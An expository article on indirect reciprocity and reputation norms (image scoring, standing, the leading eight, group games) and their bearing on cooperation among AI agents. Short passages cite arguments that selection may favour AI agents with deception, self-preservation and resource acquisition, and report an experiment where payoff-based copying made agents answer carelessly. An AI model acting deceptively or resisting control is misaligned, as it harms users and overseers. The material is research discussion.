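# Indirect reciprocity and reputation systems as selection for cooperative AI agents

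## Reputation, selection and the donation game

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that rests on reputation. One agent gives something up to help another, other agents learn of it, and one of them later helps the first agent because of what it did. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) explains that economists and biologists came to the subject with different questions. Economists wanted to know why strangers who meet once, for example in an online auction, deal honestly with each other. Biologists wanted to know why humans, unlike ants, bees or termites, cooperate so much with non-relatives.

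AI agents are a newer case. They are programs, now usually built on large language models, that act for a person or an organisation: they buy, book, negotiate, write code or hand work to other agents. When an agent deals with a counterpart only once, the counterpart cannot later reward or punish its conduct, and only others acting on the agent's reputation can. The question is whether reputation could be enough to make cooperative agents multiply at the expense of the rest, and what conditions this would require.

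### The game and its payoffs

Most of the theory uses the donation game. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) give the standard setup in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. In each round, two members of a very large population are picked at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or defect, which changes neither payoff. In the examples that follow, c is 1 and b is 5.

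A donor that will never play again does better by refusing, since it keeps its 1 and the recipient can do nothing about it. The same holds if two agents each take one turn as donor and one as recipient. The first agent's total is then:

| | Other agent helps | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First agent helps | 4 | −1 |
| First agent refuses | 5 | 0 |

Each agent gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever the other does. But if both refuse, they get nothing, when they could have had 4 each by helping. This pattern is called the Prisoner's Dilemma.

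Suppose some agents in a population always help, while the others, the defectors, accept help but never give it. No agent knows another's past, so donors cannot choose whom to help based on it. If a share x of the population helps, an agent that takes one turn in each role expects 5x − 1 as a helper and 5x as a defector. With 80% helpers, a helper expects 3 and a defector 4. With 10% helpers, they expect −0.5 and 0.5. Defectors are ahead by 1 in every mixture because both kinds can expect the same help, but only helpers lose 1 by giving it.

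In this literature, "cooperation" means only that one agent accepts a loss to give another a larger gain. Two bidding agents that help each other rig an auction are cooperating in this sense.

### Why payoffs turn into numbers

The defector's lead matters because, in these models, strategies that earn more become more common. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ, the differences affect how many successors they leave, and successors resemble the members they came from. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission satisfies the conditions as well as genetic inheritance does. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

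Evolutionary game theory applies this reasoning to strategies, so it doesn't need to assume that players work out what is good for them. Nowak and Sigmund assume only that successful strategies spread, whether by inheritance, imitation or learning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple rule for how fast this happens. A strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average score and divided by the population's average score. Scores include a base level that every agent has before it meets anyone. If the base is 10 and 80% of agents help, helpers score 13, defectors 14 and the population 13.2 on average, so the helpers' share falls to 80 × 13 / 13.2, or about 78.8%. Helpers become a minority after about eighteen generations and keep shrinking towards zero. A higher base would slow the decline without reversing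 it. Selection in this population also lowers the average gain from the game, from 3.2 at the start towards zero.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. More exactly, the common strategy must earn more against itself than any alternative earns against it or, if the two are equal, it must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Always refusing to help meets this test, because a defector among defectors earns 0 while a lone helper earns −1. Always helping does not, because a lone defector among helpers earns 5 while the helpers earn 4.

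### What selection could mean for AI agents

All three of Lewontin's conditions have plausible counterparts in software. Two shopping agents may run on different models, or on the same model with different tools, spending limits or system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any task). Operators reuse prompts that worked last time. Users stay with some agents and drop others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that developers already build their next generation of models on their most successful systems, and that rival companies imitate those systems.

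Success is less obvious for AI agents than for players in the donation game. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, which need not depend on what it earns from dealing with other agents. Operators might copy an agent because it is cheap to run, or because users like its manner. Reputation can favour cooperators only to the extent that losing partners leaves an agent with fewer copies. Hendrycks expects much of the selection pressure to work against cooperators, and lists deception, self-preservation and skill at acquiring resources among the traits that could give an agent an edge.

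Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. All ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the market, agents paid for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) they produced but paid no penalty for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving prompts told the model to answer at once without showing any working. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so the change came entirely from which prompts the experimenters copied and how the copies varied.

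These agents never interacted with one another, so the experiment has no bearing on cooperation. It does show that copying by payoff can quickly change how language-model agents behave, and in a direction nobody asked for. Whether such selection acts on AI agents outside the laboratory is a separate, disputed question.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Cooperation can survive selection only if some mechanism directs more help to helpers than to defectors. Suppose a man lends his neighbour a ladder, and a month later the neighbour lends him a drill. This is direct reciprocity, in which two parties repay each other. If a woman he has never helped lends him the drill because she heard about the ladder, that is indirect reciprocity.

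Direct reciprocity works when the same two agents are likely enough to meet again. Suppose each agent takes a turn as donor at every meeting, and the chance of another meeting is always w. Two agents that help each other until one refuses each earn 4 per meeting, over an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings. A defector gets 5 from such a partner at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping earns more than defecting if 4/(1 − w) is greater than 5, so w must be above 1/5. In general, w must be above c/b.

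In a large population, w is often close to zero. The 2018 paper *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* adds that direct reciprocity requires agents to remember their last encounter with each partner perfectly, but memory is limited, agents misread each other's behaviour, and nobody can maintain relations with everyone.

To discipline cheats, donors need information about particular agents, so that they can refuse help to the ones that cheated. Nowak and Sigmund explain what goes wrong without it. If each member helps everybody until someone cheats it and then refuses everybody, the community refuses the original cheat only after many rounds, and in the meantime it refuses agents that did nothing wrong. If instead all members stop helping at the first defection anywhere, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. A discriminator is an agent that uses information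 about individuals to help recipients in good repute and refuse the rest.

The phrase "indirect reciprocity" also covers what Nowak and Sigmund call upstream reciprocity, in which somebody who has just received help goes on to help a third person. Upstream reciprocity does not direct help towards those who give it, and in a population that mixes at random it cannot keep defectors from taking over. From here on, the term refers only to help that depends on the recipient's reputation, which is the form that matters for reputation systems.

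### What a reputation model takes for granted

Every model of cooperation through reputation makes three assumptions about the agent whose conduct is in question:

1. The agent will need partners again.
2. It hurts the agent when they refuse.
3. The agent's record follows it to them.

Glynatsi and colleagues show that a donor gains by helping a recipient in good standing if and only if the product of two quantities exceeds c. The first is how much helping, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of having a good name. The second is how much more a good name is worth in the long run than a bad one.

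In the simplest case, donors help only recipients with good reputations, and an agent's previous reputation has no effect on its next one. A good reputation is then worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. Each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any game, so on average it will be a recipient once before it next acts as donor and observers judge it again. An agent that gives up 1 to earn a good reputation therefore receives, on average, one act of help worth 5.

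If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, the difference between the two chances shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2μ. Helping is then worthwhile as long as 5(1 − 2μ) is greater than 1, which means observers must err less than 40% of the time. This threshold is surprisingly high, but it comes from a model with an infinite population in which everybody always shares the same opinion of each agent, mistaken or not.

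The same condition suggests how AI agents might fall outside the theory. If a user starts an agent for a single task and deletes it afterwards, the agent gains nothing from a good reputation. Its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whom others can hold to account, can still benefit, provided that observers connect the two. An agent that can always find partners who do not check records loses little when those who do check refuse it. If observers cannot tell who did what, an agent has the same reputation whether it helps or refuses, so the difference between the two chances is zero and no value of b can satisfy the condition.

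Three terms describe how well a record follows an agent. Observability is the chance that a partner knows how the agent behaved before. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pass for independent ones, for instance to have them vouch for each other. Both manoeuvres get easier as new identities become easier to create, and a separate group of models covers the damage they do.

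### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show what follows from stated assumptions, often including an exact threshold such as the 40% above, but not whether a real population meets those assumptions. Modelers make several of the usual assumptions, such as random pairing and everyone sharing the same opinion of each individual, because they keep the mathematics tractable.

Experiments with people test part of this. In the basic design, which Nowak and Sigmund describe, each participant receives some money and gets repeated chances to give part of it to another, anonymous participant who will never be able to return the favour. The experimenters vary what donors learn about recipients' pasts to find out whether this information causes people to give more, or to give to different recipients. But the participants stay the same throughout and nobody copies the richest of them, so these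 experiments test behaviour and provide little evidence about selection. The participants are also humans with lifelong habits of fairness and gossip.

Experiments with language-model agents test the agents of interest directly, though a result for one model and prompt may not hold for another. If the experimenter also copies the successful agents, selection can be observed, but the experiment needs a control because the copying may itself change behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues ran such a control, removing two agents at random each round and copying prompts from randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it could also mean that a model asked to reword a prompt tends to make it more thorough. A study of cooperation without such a control leaves it unclear whether payoffs caused any change in cooperation.

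Online marketplaces, agent registries, web certificates and China's social credit system provide a different kind of evidence, with real money at stake and people who profit from cheating. They can reveal attacks and failures that no model included. They are less informative about causes, because no one assigns reputations at random in a working market. Most of the parties with a reputation to lose have also so far been people and firms rather than AI agents. Design proposals for AI agents are the weakest evidence. A good proposal can show that the parts of a reputation system are compatible in theory, but only use, and preferably attack, can show whether they work in practice.

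## Image scoring: judging others only by what they did

A discriminator needs an assessment rule, also called a social norm, to turn what it knows about an agent's conduct into a reputation. The simplest rule depends only on the act, so helping is good and refusing is bad, no matter who asked for help. In two papers issued together, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) named this rule image scoring and tested whether selection would favour agents that used it.

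### The 1998 simulations

The first paper simulates a population of 100 agents over successive generations. Every agent starts with an image score of 0. The program repeatedly draws a donor and a recipient at random. The donor gains one point if it helps and loses one if it refuses, while the recipient's score doesn't change. Scores run from −5 to +5, and every agent knows every other agent's score.

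An agent's strategy is a whole number k between −5 and +6, and the agent helps any recipient whose score is at least k. An agent with k = −5 helps everyone, because no score is lower, while one with k = +6 is a defector and helps no one, because no score is that high. An agent with k = 0 helps anyone whose score is zero or higher, including newcomers, who have not yet had a chance to act. Nowak and Sigmund count every strategy with k of 0 or less as cooperative because it helps newcomers.

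Help gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the donor. Each interaction also added 0.1 to payoffs to keep them from going negative. Each generation had 125 meetings among 100 agents, an average of 2.5 per agent, so hardly any pair met twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. At the end of the generation, agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring inherited the parent's k but not its score.

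In the run that the paper describes in detail, the population started with a random mix of strategies. After 20 generations most agents had a k of −4, −1 or 0, and by generation 166 all had k = 0. Without mutation, every population eventually settled on a single strategy. That strategy was not always cooperative, but cooperation won more often when agents had more meetings per generation. About two meetings per agent could be enough for cooperation to win. This is surprisingly few, because a defector with two meetings can be punished only if it acts first as donor and then as recipient, which happens one time in four.

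Nowak and Sigmund then added mutation, giving each offspring a 1 in 1,000 chance of a randomly chosen strategy, and raised the number of meetings to 300. Cooperation now rose and fell in cycles. Populations with k = 0 or −1 lasted a long time, but agents that helped nearly everyone slowly became more common by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, until discriminators drove the defectors out. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the available strategies, cooperative populations survived much longer.

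### How much others need to know

Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values to find out how much information image scoring requires. An agent is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. A discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability q, the observability, and otherwise assumes the recipient is good.

Suppose nearly all agents are discriminators in good repute, and count payoffs over one turn as donor and one as recipient. A discriminator pays c and receives b, so it earns b − c. A rare defector pays nothing. Once it has refused somebody, donors who know this refuse it in turn, but a share 1 − q of donors don't know and help it anyway. It therefore earns (1 − q)b. Discriminators earn more if

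b − c > (1 − q)b,

which simplifies to qb > c, or **q > c/b**.

If help is worth b = 5 to the recipient and costs the donor c = 1, donors must know more than 20% of their recipients' records for discriminators to earn more than defectors. If they know only 10%, a defector earns 4.5 and a discriminator 4, so defectors spread. With so little information, discriminators would earn more only if help were worth more than ten times its cost.

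The calculation leaves out the defector's first meetings, when it still has a clean record. Agents must live long enough for the later refusals to outweigh this head start. In Nowak and Sigmund's version, where each meeting puts an agent in one role or the other with equal chance, the average number of meetings in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 5 and c = 1 this gives:

| Observability q | Discriminator earns | Rare, exposed defector earns | Lifetime meetings must exceed |
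|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.75 | 9 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.5 | no number is enough |

Nowak and Sigmund compare q > c/b to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favors helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b. In their condition, acquaintance replaces relatedness.

As a population grows, agents are less likely to know how a partner has behaved. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents saw each interaction, and agents averaged the same number of meetings regardless of population size. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. A few witnesses per transaction would therefore do little to sustain cooperation in a large market of AI agents unless the witnesses passed on what they saw.

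The condition also assumes that discriminators are already common. If they make up a share x of the population, only a share qx of donors both know an agent's record and act on it. In a long series of meetings, a good reputation is worth qxb, so x must exceed c/(qb). With b = 5c and half of all records known, more than 40% of the population must be discriminators before they outperform defectors. A lone discriminator among defectors helps strangers and gets nothing back. Heller and Mohlin (2015), who studied a Prisoner's Dilemma between randomly matched agents with limited information about each other, proved that defection is evolutionarily stable however much the agents can observe. Reputation can protect existing cooperation, but somebody has to introduce enough discriminators first.

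### What a refusal costs the agent that refuses

Under image scoring, a donor that refuses to help a defector loses as much reputation as one that refuses to help an honest agent, so discriminators lose reputation by punishing others.

Honest mistakes make the problem worse. Take a population of discriminators who all know each other's records, and suppose agent A means to help B but a network failure prevents it:

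1. Observers see only that B got no help, so A becomes bad.
2. A needs help from C. C follows its rule and refuses, and C becomes bad as well.
3. C needs help from D, which refuses and becomes bad.
4. A meets E, who is in good repute, and helps. A is good again, but D is still bad and will be refused by the next donor it meets.

The population has now missed three acts of help, one through the network failure and two through refusals. Each would have created a net gain of 4, and nobody intended to cheat. On average, a bad agent is a recipient once before it can clear its name as a donor, so it turns one other agent bad. The number of bad agents therefore doesn't shrink by itself, and new accidents keep adding to it. If 1% of intended acts of help fail and each agent is both donor and recipient in every round, the share of agents in good repute falls by 1% per round. It halves after 69 rounds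 and continues towards zero.

Accidental failures to help do less damage when agents don't know every record. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund point out that a chain of refusals stops when a bad agent meets either an unconditional helper or a discriminator that doesn't know its record. With the same 1% failure rate but only half of all records known, about 98% of agents keep a good reputation. So image scoring needs q, the probability of knowing an agent's record, to be above c/b, but it handles accidental failures badly when q is close to 1.

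Even without chains of refusals, a donor has a reason to break the rule. Refusing a recipient it knows to be bad saves the donor 1 but gives it a bad reputation, which in a population of discriminators loses it 5q on average before its next turn as donor. If q is above 20%, the donor does better by helping. Reputation deters defectors above the same threshold, so under image scoring, a reputation valuable enough to stop agents from cheating also stops them from punishing cheats.

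### How unconditional helpers let defectors in

Once defectors have died out, and as long as nobody makes mistakes, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically. Everyone helps, has a good reputation and earns 4. Selection therefore favors neither, and their shares of the population drift at random.

The share of discriminators after this drift determines whether the next defector spreads. Suppose donors know all records and agents live long enough that the defector's first meetings don't matter. If 30% of agents are discriminators, the defector gets help only from the other 70% and earns 3.5, less than everyone else. If discriminators have drifted down to 10%, it earns 4.5 and spreads. The threshold is 20% discriminators, below which a defector earns more than the others.

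When lives are short, defectors can also spread temporarily. Nowak and Sigmund's second paper analyses a two-round game in which each agent acts once as donor and once as recipient per round. For b = 5 and c = 1, defectors fail at once if discriminators make up more than 40% of the population, and take over if discriminators make up less than 25%. Between these values, defectors spread at first and then die out. While defectors are present, discriminators gain on unconditional helpers because they can refuse defectors in the last round without being penalised later. As a result, the population has more discriminators once the defectors have gone.

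Frequent invasion attempts by defectors can therefore protect a population, because they restore the discriminators before drift removes too many of them. Defectors take over only if they appear rarely. This result, which Nowak and Sigmund found counterintuitive, depends on the details of the model. When they replaced the fixed number of rounds with a constant chance of another round, the middle zone disappeared.

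### Two re-examinations

In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) asked why image scoring had done so well in the simulations if individuals had no interest in using it. In the 1998 model, a donor's choice affects its future income only through its own score, so a self-interested donor should consider its own score and ignore the recipient's. In the 1998 paper, simulations of such strategies produced cooperation in less than 0.1% of interactions. If no donor looks at recipients' scores, a high score brings no help, so donors have no reason to earn one.

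Leimar and Hammerstein suspected that chance had hidden this weakness. The original simulations followed one small, closed group, in which a strategy can become universal by luck even if it earns slightly less than its rivals. Leimar and Hammerstein instead used an island model, a set of groups with some migration between them, which let them vary the strength of random drift. Selection eliminated image scoring unless drift was very strong or helpers gave up very little. This undermines the most encouraging result from 1998, which came from a group of 100 in which helpers gave up only one tenth of what recipients gained.

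Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, reanalysed the equations of the second 1998 paper with errors added, and concluded that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once agents make mistakes. Cooperation was stable in their model if agents used standing, a rule that does not penalise a donor for refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation.

Errors matter because they keep some agents in bad repute even when there are no defectors. Discriminators damage their own reputations by refusing to help these agents, while unconditional helpers keep theirs. Selection, rather than drift alone, then increases the share of unconditional helpers as long as a good reputation is worth more than c. Their advantage ends when discriminators have become so few that a good reputation is worth exactly c. At that point a defector, which saves c but forgoes the good reputation,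 earns as much as everyone else, so selection no longer keeps defectors out.

Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, point out that the analytical work on errors concerns binary scoring, the simplest case of image scoring, in which an agent is either good or bad. Under a finer score, an agent with a long record of helping might keep its good reputation after one lapse, so the binary result may not hold for every system that counts good and bad acts.

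### What speaks for image scoring

The main argument for image scoring is that observers only have to know whether the donor helped. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund thought a rule based on standing was probably closer to how human communities work, but they defended image scoring as less demanding and still workable. They also warned that mistakes can spread under the standing rule, because an onlooker who sees A refuse B but knows nothing about B may take a deserved refusal for a selfish one.

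Panchanathan and Boyd agree that image scoring needs less information than standing because it uses only actions, while standing also requires knowledge of intent. But their result weakens the claim that image scoring works. Software agents will sometimes fail to deliver because of an outage or a misread instruction, so a model without errors describes them poorly.

A registry of AI agents could apply image scoring using only a list of completed and refused requests. But it would give the same score to an agent that refused a known fraudster and one that refused an honest customer. To score them differently, it would also need the reputation of whoever was refused, which depends on how that agent had treated others and on those others' reputations at the time.

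## Standing and the leading eight: judging a refusal by who was refused

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a remedy in 1986, twelve years before the image-scoring papers. Under his rule, called standing, an agent loses its good reputation by refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation, but not by refusing one with a bad reputation. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, points out that direct reciprocity has the same problem and solution. Two players who each copy the other's last move will take turns retaliating after one accidental defection. The chain ends if the player who defected by mistake accepts one retaliation and goes back to helping.

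### Four rules compared

If observers consider the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, they have four situations to judge as good or bad, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) defines three that researchers have studied often. Under simple standing, a donor is good if it helps anyone or refuses a bad recipient. Under stern judging, a donor is good if it helps a good recipient or refuses a bad one. Under shunning, a donor is good only if it helps a good recipient. The table adds image scoring for comparison.

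| Rule | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient | Gain from refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | −4 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 1 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 6 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 1 |

The last column compares refusing a bad recipient with helping it, for b = 5 and c = 1. It assumes that all donors know all records and help only good recipients, so a good name is worth 5 until the agent next acts as donor. Refusing always saves the donor 1. Under image scoring the donor also loses its good name, for a net loss of 4. Under simple standing the donor keeps its good name either way, so refusing is better by 1. Under stern judging the donor keeps its good name only if it refuses, so refusing is better by 6.

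Under shunning, a donor that meets a bad recipient also does better by refusing, but it becomes bad whatever it does. Discriminators always refuse bad recipients, so in practice they fare the same under shunning as under image scoring. If 1% of intended acts of help fail, the share of agents with good reputations declines towards zero under both rules, but settles at about 99% under simple standing and stern judging.

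Simple standing and stern judging also weaken the threat from unconditional helpers, whose spread lets defectors in. If 1% of agents have a bad reputation, an unconditional helper loses 1 unit of payoff by helping a bad recipient in one donor turn out of a hundred, so under simple standing it earns 0.01 less per turn than a discriminator. Under stern judging it also loses its good reputation each time it helps a bad recipient, which widens the gap to 0.06. Both gaps are small, but they favour the discriminator, whereas under image scoring the unconditional helper earns more.

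Agents gain from following either of these two rules until observers get 40% of verdicts wrong. This is the limit derived earlier, and it applies to both rules because neither takes the donor's previous reputation into account. But a population can be stable without being very cooperative. The equations of Glynatsi and colleagues imply that if observers get 30% of verdicts wrong, 30% of agents have a bad reputation at any time and 30% of requests for help are refused.

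### Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search

Observers could also consider the donor's reputation. Perhaps an agent with a bad reputation should not get credit for refusing to help another bad agent. A first-order rule uses only the donor's act, a second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule also adds the donor's reputation.

A third-order rule covers eight situations, because the donor can be good or bad, the recipient can be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse. Each situation can get one of two verdicts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Agents also need an action rule, which determines whether they help, given their own reputation and the recipient's. Those reputations combine in four ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules, including always helping and always refusing. Sigmund remarks that most of the 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of assessment and action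 rules are nonsensical.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every combination of assessment rule and action rule in 2004. They assumed that an agent that means to help may fail to, and that an observer may report the wrong verdict to the public. For each combination, they asked whether a population using it would cooperate at a high rate, and whether a few agents with a different action rule could earn more than the rest. Only eight assessment rules, each with its own action rule, passed both tests, and they are known as the leading eight.

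### Five fixed verdicts and three free ones

The eight rules agree on five of the eight situations:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | either | good |
| Bad | Bad | either | either |

Each "either" can independently be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Image scoring and shunning are not among them because under both, a good donor becomes bad by refusing a bad recipient. Only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's own reputation. The other six are third-order rules, which take it into account. Under staying, for example, a donor that meets a bad recipient keeps its current reputation.

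*The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) describes successful rules as all being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Good agents help each other and stay good. They refuse to help bad agents and keep their good reputation when they do. An agent that has become bad makes amends by helping a good one, and others then treat it as good again.

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, derive the five fixed verdicts one by one. Their argument starts from a population where errors are rare and nearly everyone is good. Good donors must refuse bad recipients, because otherwise a bad name would cost nothing and nobody would have a reason to help. The verdicts then follow:

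- A good donor that helps a good recipient must stay good, or ordinary cooperation would ruin reputations.
- A good donor that refuses a good recipient must become bad, or it could save c for free.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient must stay good, or the population would never recover from errors, as happens under image scoring.
- A bad donor must become good by helping a good recipient and stay bad by refusing one. Otherwise it would have no way back, or no reason to pay for it.

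The remaining three verdicts hardly matter for stability. A good donor keeps its good name when it refuses a bad recipient, so it has no reason to give up c to help one, whichever verdict helping would bring. The other two verdicts apply only when two bad agents meet, which seldom happens when nearly everyone is good.

In the limit of very rare errors, the eight rules are stable whenever b is greater than c, which is true of every donation game. Murase and Hilbe also found sixteen further rules that are stable only if b is greater than 2c. Under these, a bad donor regains its good name by refusing a good recipient. An agent that refuses a good recipient therefore saves c at once and another c on its next turn as donor, while losing, on average, one benefit b in between. Under the leading eight it saves c only once, because it has to help on its next turn to recover. Requiring an offender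 to help before it regains its good name thus widens the range of conditions under which cooperation is stable.

Stability here means only that no other action rule can invade. The whole population shares one assessment rule, and a few dissenting observers can't change anyone's public reputation. Sigmund reports that when simple standing and stern judging compete within one population, so that each agent has a reputation under each rule, neither has an advantage. If unconditional helpers or defectors are also present, the population ends up either with defectors only or with a lasting mixture of the two rules.

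Selection between groups may be more decisive. Santos and colleagues describe a model by Pacheco and others in which members of a tribe imitate more successful members, while tribes with higher payoffs impose their assessment rule on other tribes. Stern judging prevailed, even though more complicated third-order rules were available. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be competition between marketplaces or registries with different rules. Based on the model, a marketplace or registry might not need a complicated rule to win.

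### How an accidental defector recovers

In the earlier example, agent A means to help B, but a network failure stops it. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and observers use any one of the leading eight.

1. Observers see A refuse B, who is good. A becomes bad.
2. A asks C for help. C refuses, saves 1 and stays good, because A is bad.
3. C asks D for help. D helps, because C is still good.
4. E, who is good, asks A for help. A pays 1 to help and becomes good.
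5. A asks F for help and receives 5.

Under image scoring, C would have become bad at step 2 and the refusals would have continued. Here, the population loses only the help B missed and the help C withheld from A. Two lost acts is also the average, although A may act as donor before it needs any help, or meet several refusals first. Murase and Hilbe's formula gives two lost acts for each failed attempt to help, and one for each good agent that observers mark as bad by mistake. If 1% of attempts fail, the population loses about 2% of its cooperation.

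A has a reason to apologise at step 4, because helping E costs it 1 and a good name is worth 5.

If E had been bad too, the result would depend on which of the eight rules observers use. Under simple standing and stern judging, A would regain its good name by refusing E. Sigmund calls this odd, because A would recover by repeating the conduct that gave it a bad reputation. Under staying, A would remain bad whatever it did to E, and would have to wait for a good recipient before it could recover.

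### Groups of three or more

AI agents may also work in groups, for instance when several contribute data or computing time to a joint task. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search to groups. In its game, each member of a randomly chosen group can contribute 1 to a pool. The pool is multiplied by R, which is greater than 1 but less than the size of the group, and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed.

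With three members and R = 2, each gains 1 if all contribute. If one holds back, it gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each. Holding back is always better for the individual, as in the donation game.

Observers now have to consider whether the other two members are both good, both bad or one of each. This makes twelve situations to judge and six in which an agent must choose an action, or 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues checked them all, setting the rates of failed contributions, undeserved good reputations and undeserved bad ones at 2% each. With R = 2, they found 656 combinations that were cooperative and stable. As contributing became less rewarding, the number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1.

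The 128 survivors share a principle that Wei and colleagues phrase as "all good, help; one bad, halt". It fixes five of the twelve verdicts. An agent whose partners are both good becomes good by contributing and bad by holding back, whatever its own reputation was. A good agent with exactly one bad partner stays good if it holds back. The other seven can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules, each with one stable cooperative action rule. The researchers found the same pattern in groups of four, with 2,048 combinations.

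When defectors are rare, a defector is nearly always the only bad member of its group, so good agents that held back only when all their partners were bad would almost never punish anyone. Groups in which both partners are bad are too rare to affect stability, which explains why all the verdicts about them are free.

Refusing to contribute to a group with a bad member also harms its good members. Suppose A and B are good and C is bad. A and B both withhold their contributions because C is in the group, so neither benefits from the other's. C is expected to contribute, since both its partners are good, and regains a good reputation by doing so. With R = 2, C loses 0.33 while A and B gain 0.67 each. If C always defects, nobody contributes and everyone gets zero.

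Errors therefore do more damage in groups. In Wei and colleagues' approximation for low error rates, each percentage point of failed contributions lowers the payoff in a group of three by about 3% of the maximum, and each percentage point of undeserved bad reputations lowers it by about 2%. For the leading eight in pairs, the losses are 2% and 1%.

When agents interact in pairs under the leading eight, the population always returns to the same long-run share of good agents, however many are bad at the start. But 12 of the 128 rules for groups have a tipping point. If the share of good agents starts above it, the population recovers. Otherwise, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation and cooperation collapses.

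This happens when bad agents have too few chances to regain a good reputation. Under the strictest of the twelve, a bad agent can do so only in a group whose other two members are both good. If 90% of agents are good, 81% of its groups meet this condition, but if only 10% are good, just 1% do.

The tipping point is avoidable, since the other 116 rules don't have one. In Wei and colleagues' main example, undeserved bad reputations were also 500 times as common as undeserved good ones. When they varied this ratio for one set of the rules, they found no tipping point at 20 or less. Mistakes in an agent's favour make defectors harder to detect, but they help a population escape from a state in which almost everyone has a bad reputation. The researchers recommend giving agents a fair chance to recover and limiting the spread of false accusations.

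### A test of language models as judges

Wei and colleagues also tested whether language models would judge others by the group rule. Between September and December 2025, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of three-member groups, including everyone's reputation and one member's act, and asked whether the act was acceptable. They put each case to each model 50 times.

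Given only the game and the reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whatever their partners' reputations, which is close to image scoring. The researchers then tried two prompts with more background. One summarised what the leading eight have in common in two-player games. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that holding back could sometimes be acceptable. With either prompt, the models became more willing to approve of holding back, especially when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, the case that matters most for stability, they approved of holding back in only a minority of runs.

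Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to be reliable judges of reputation, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because neither prompt stated the group rule. The models had to discover the rule, which the researchers describe as counterintuitive and which a person might also miss. The pairwise summary even included an instruction to treat it as "non-binding inspiration only". The test doesn't show whether a model would apply the rule correctly once told it.

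The wording may also have favoured contributors. The researchers labelled the acts X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden for a shared outcome. The models also only judged described acts without playing the game, and no defectors were present to exploit their leniency. The experiment shows that a developer who uses a language model as a judge should specify the assessment rule rather than rely on the model's own judgement of what is acceptable.

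### One shared opinion of each agent

All of these stability results, in pairs and in groups, assume public assessment, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of each agent at any moment. Sigmund explains that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one observer watches each encounter and everyone else adopts that observer's verdict, whether or not it is correct, so agents don't all have to see every encounter.

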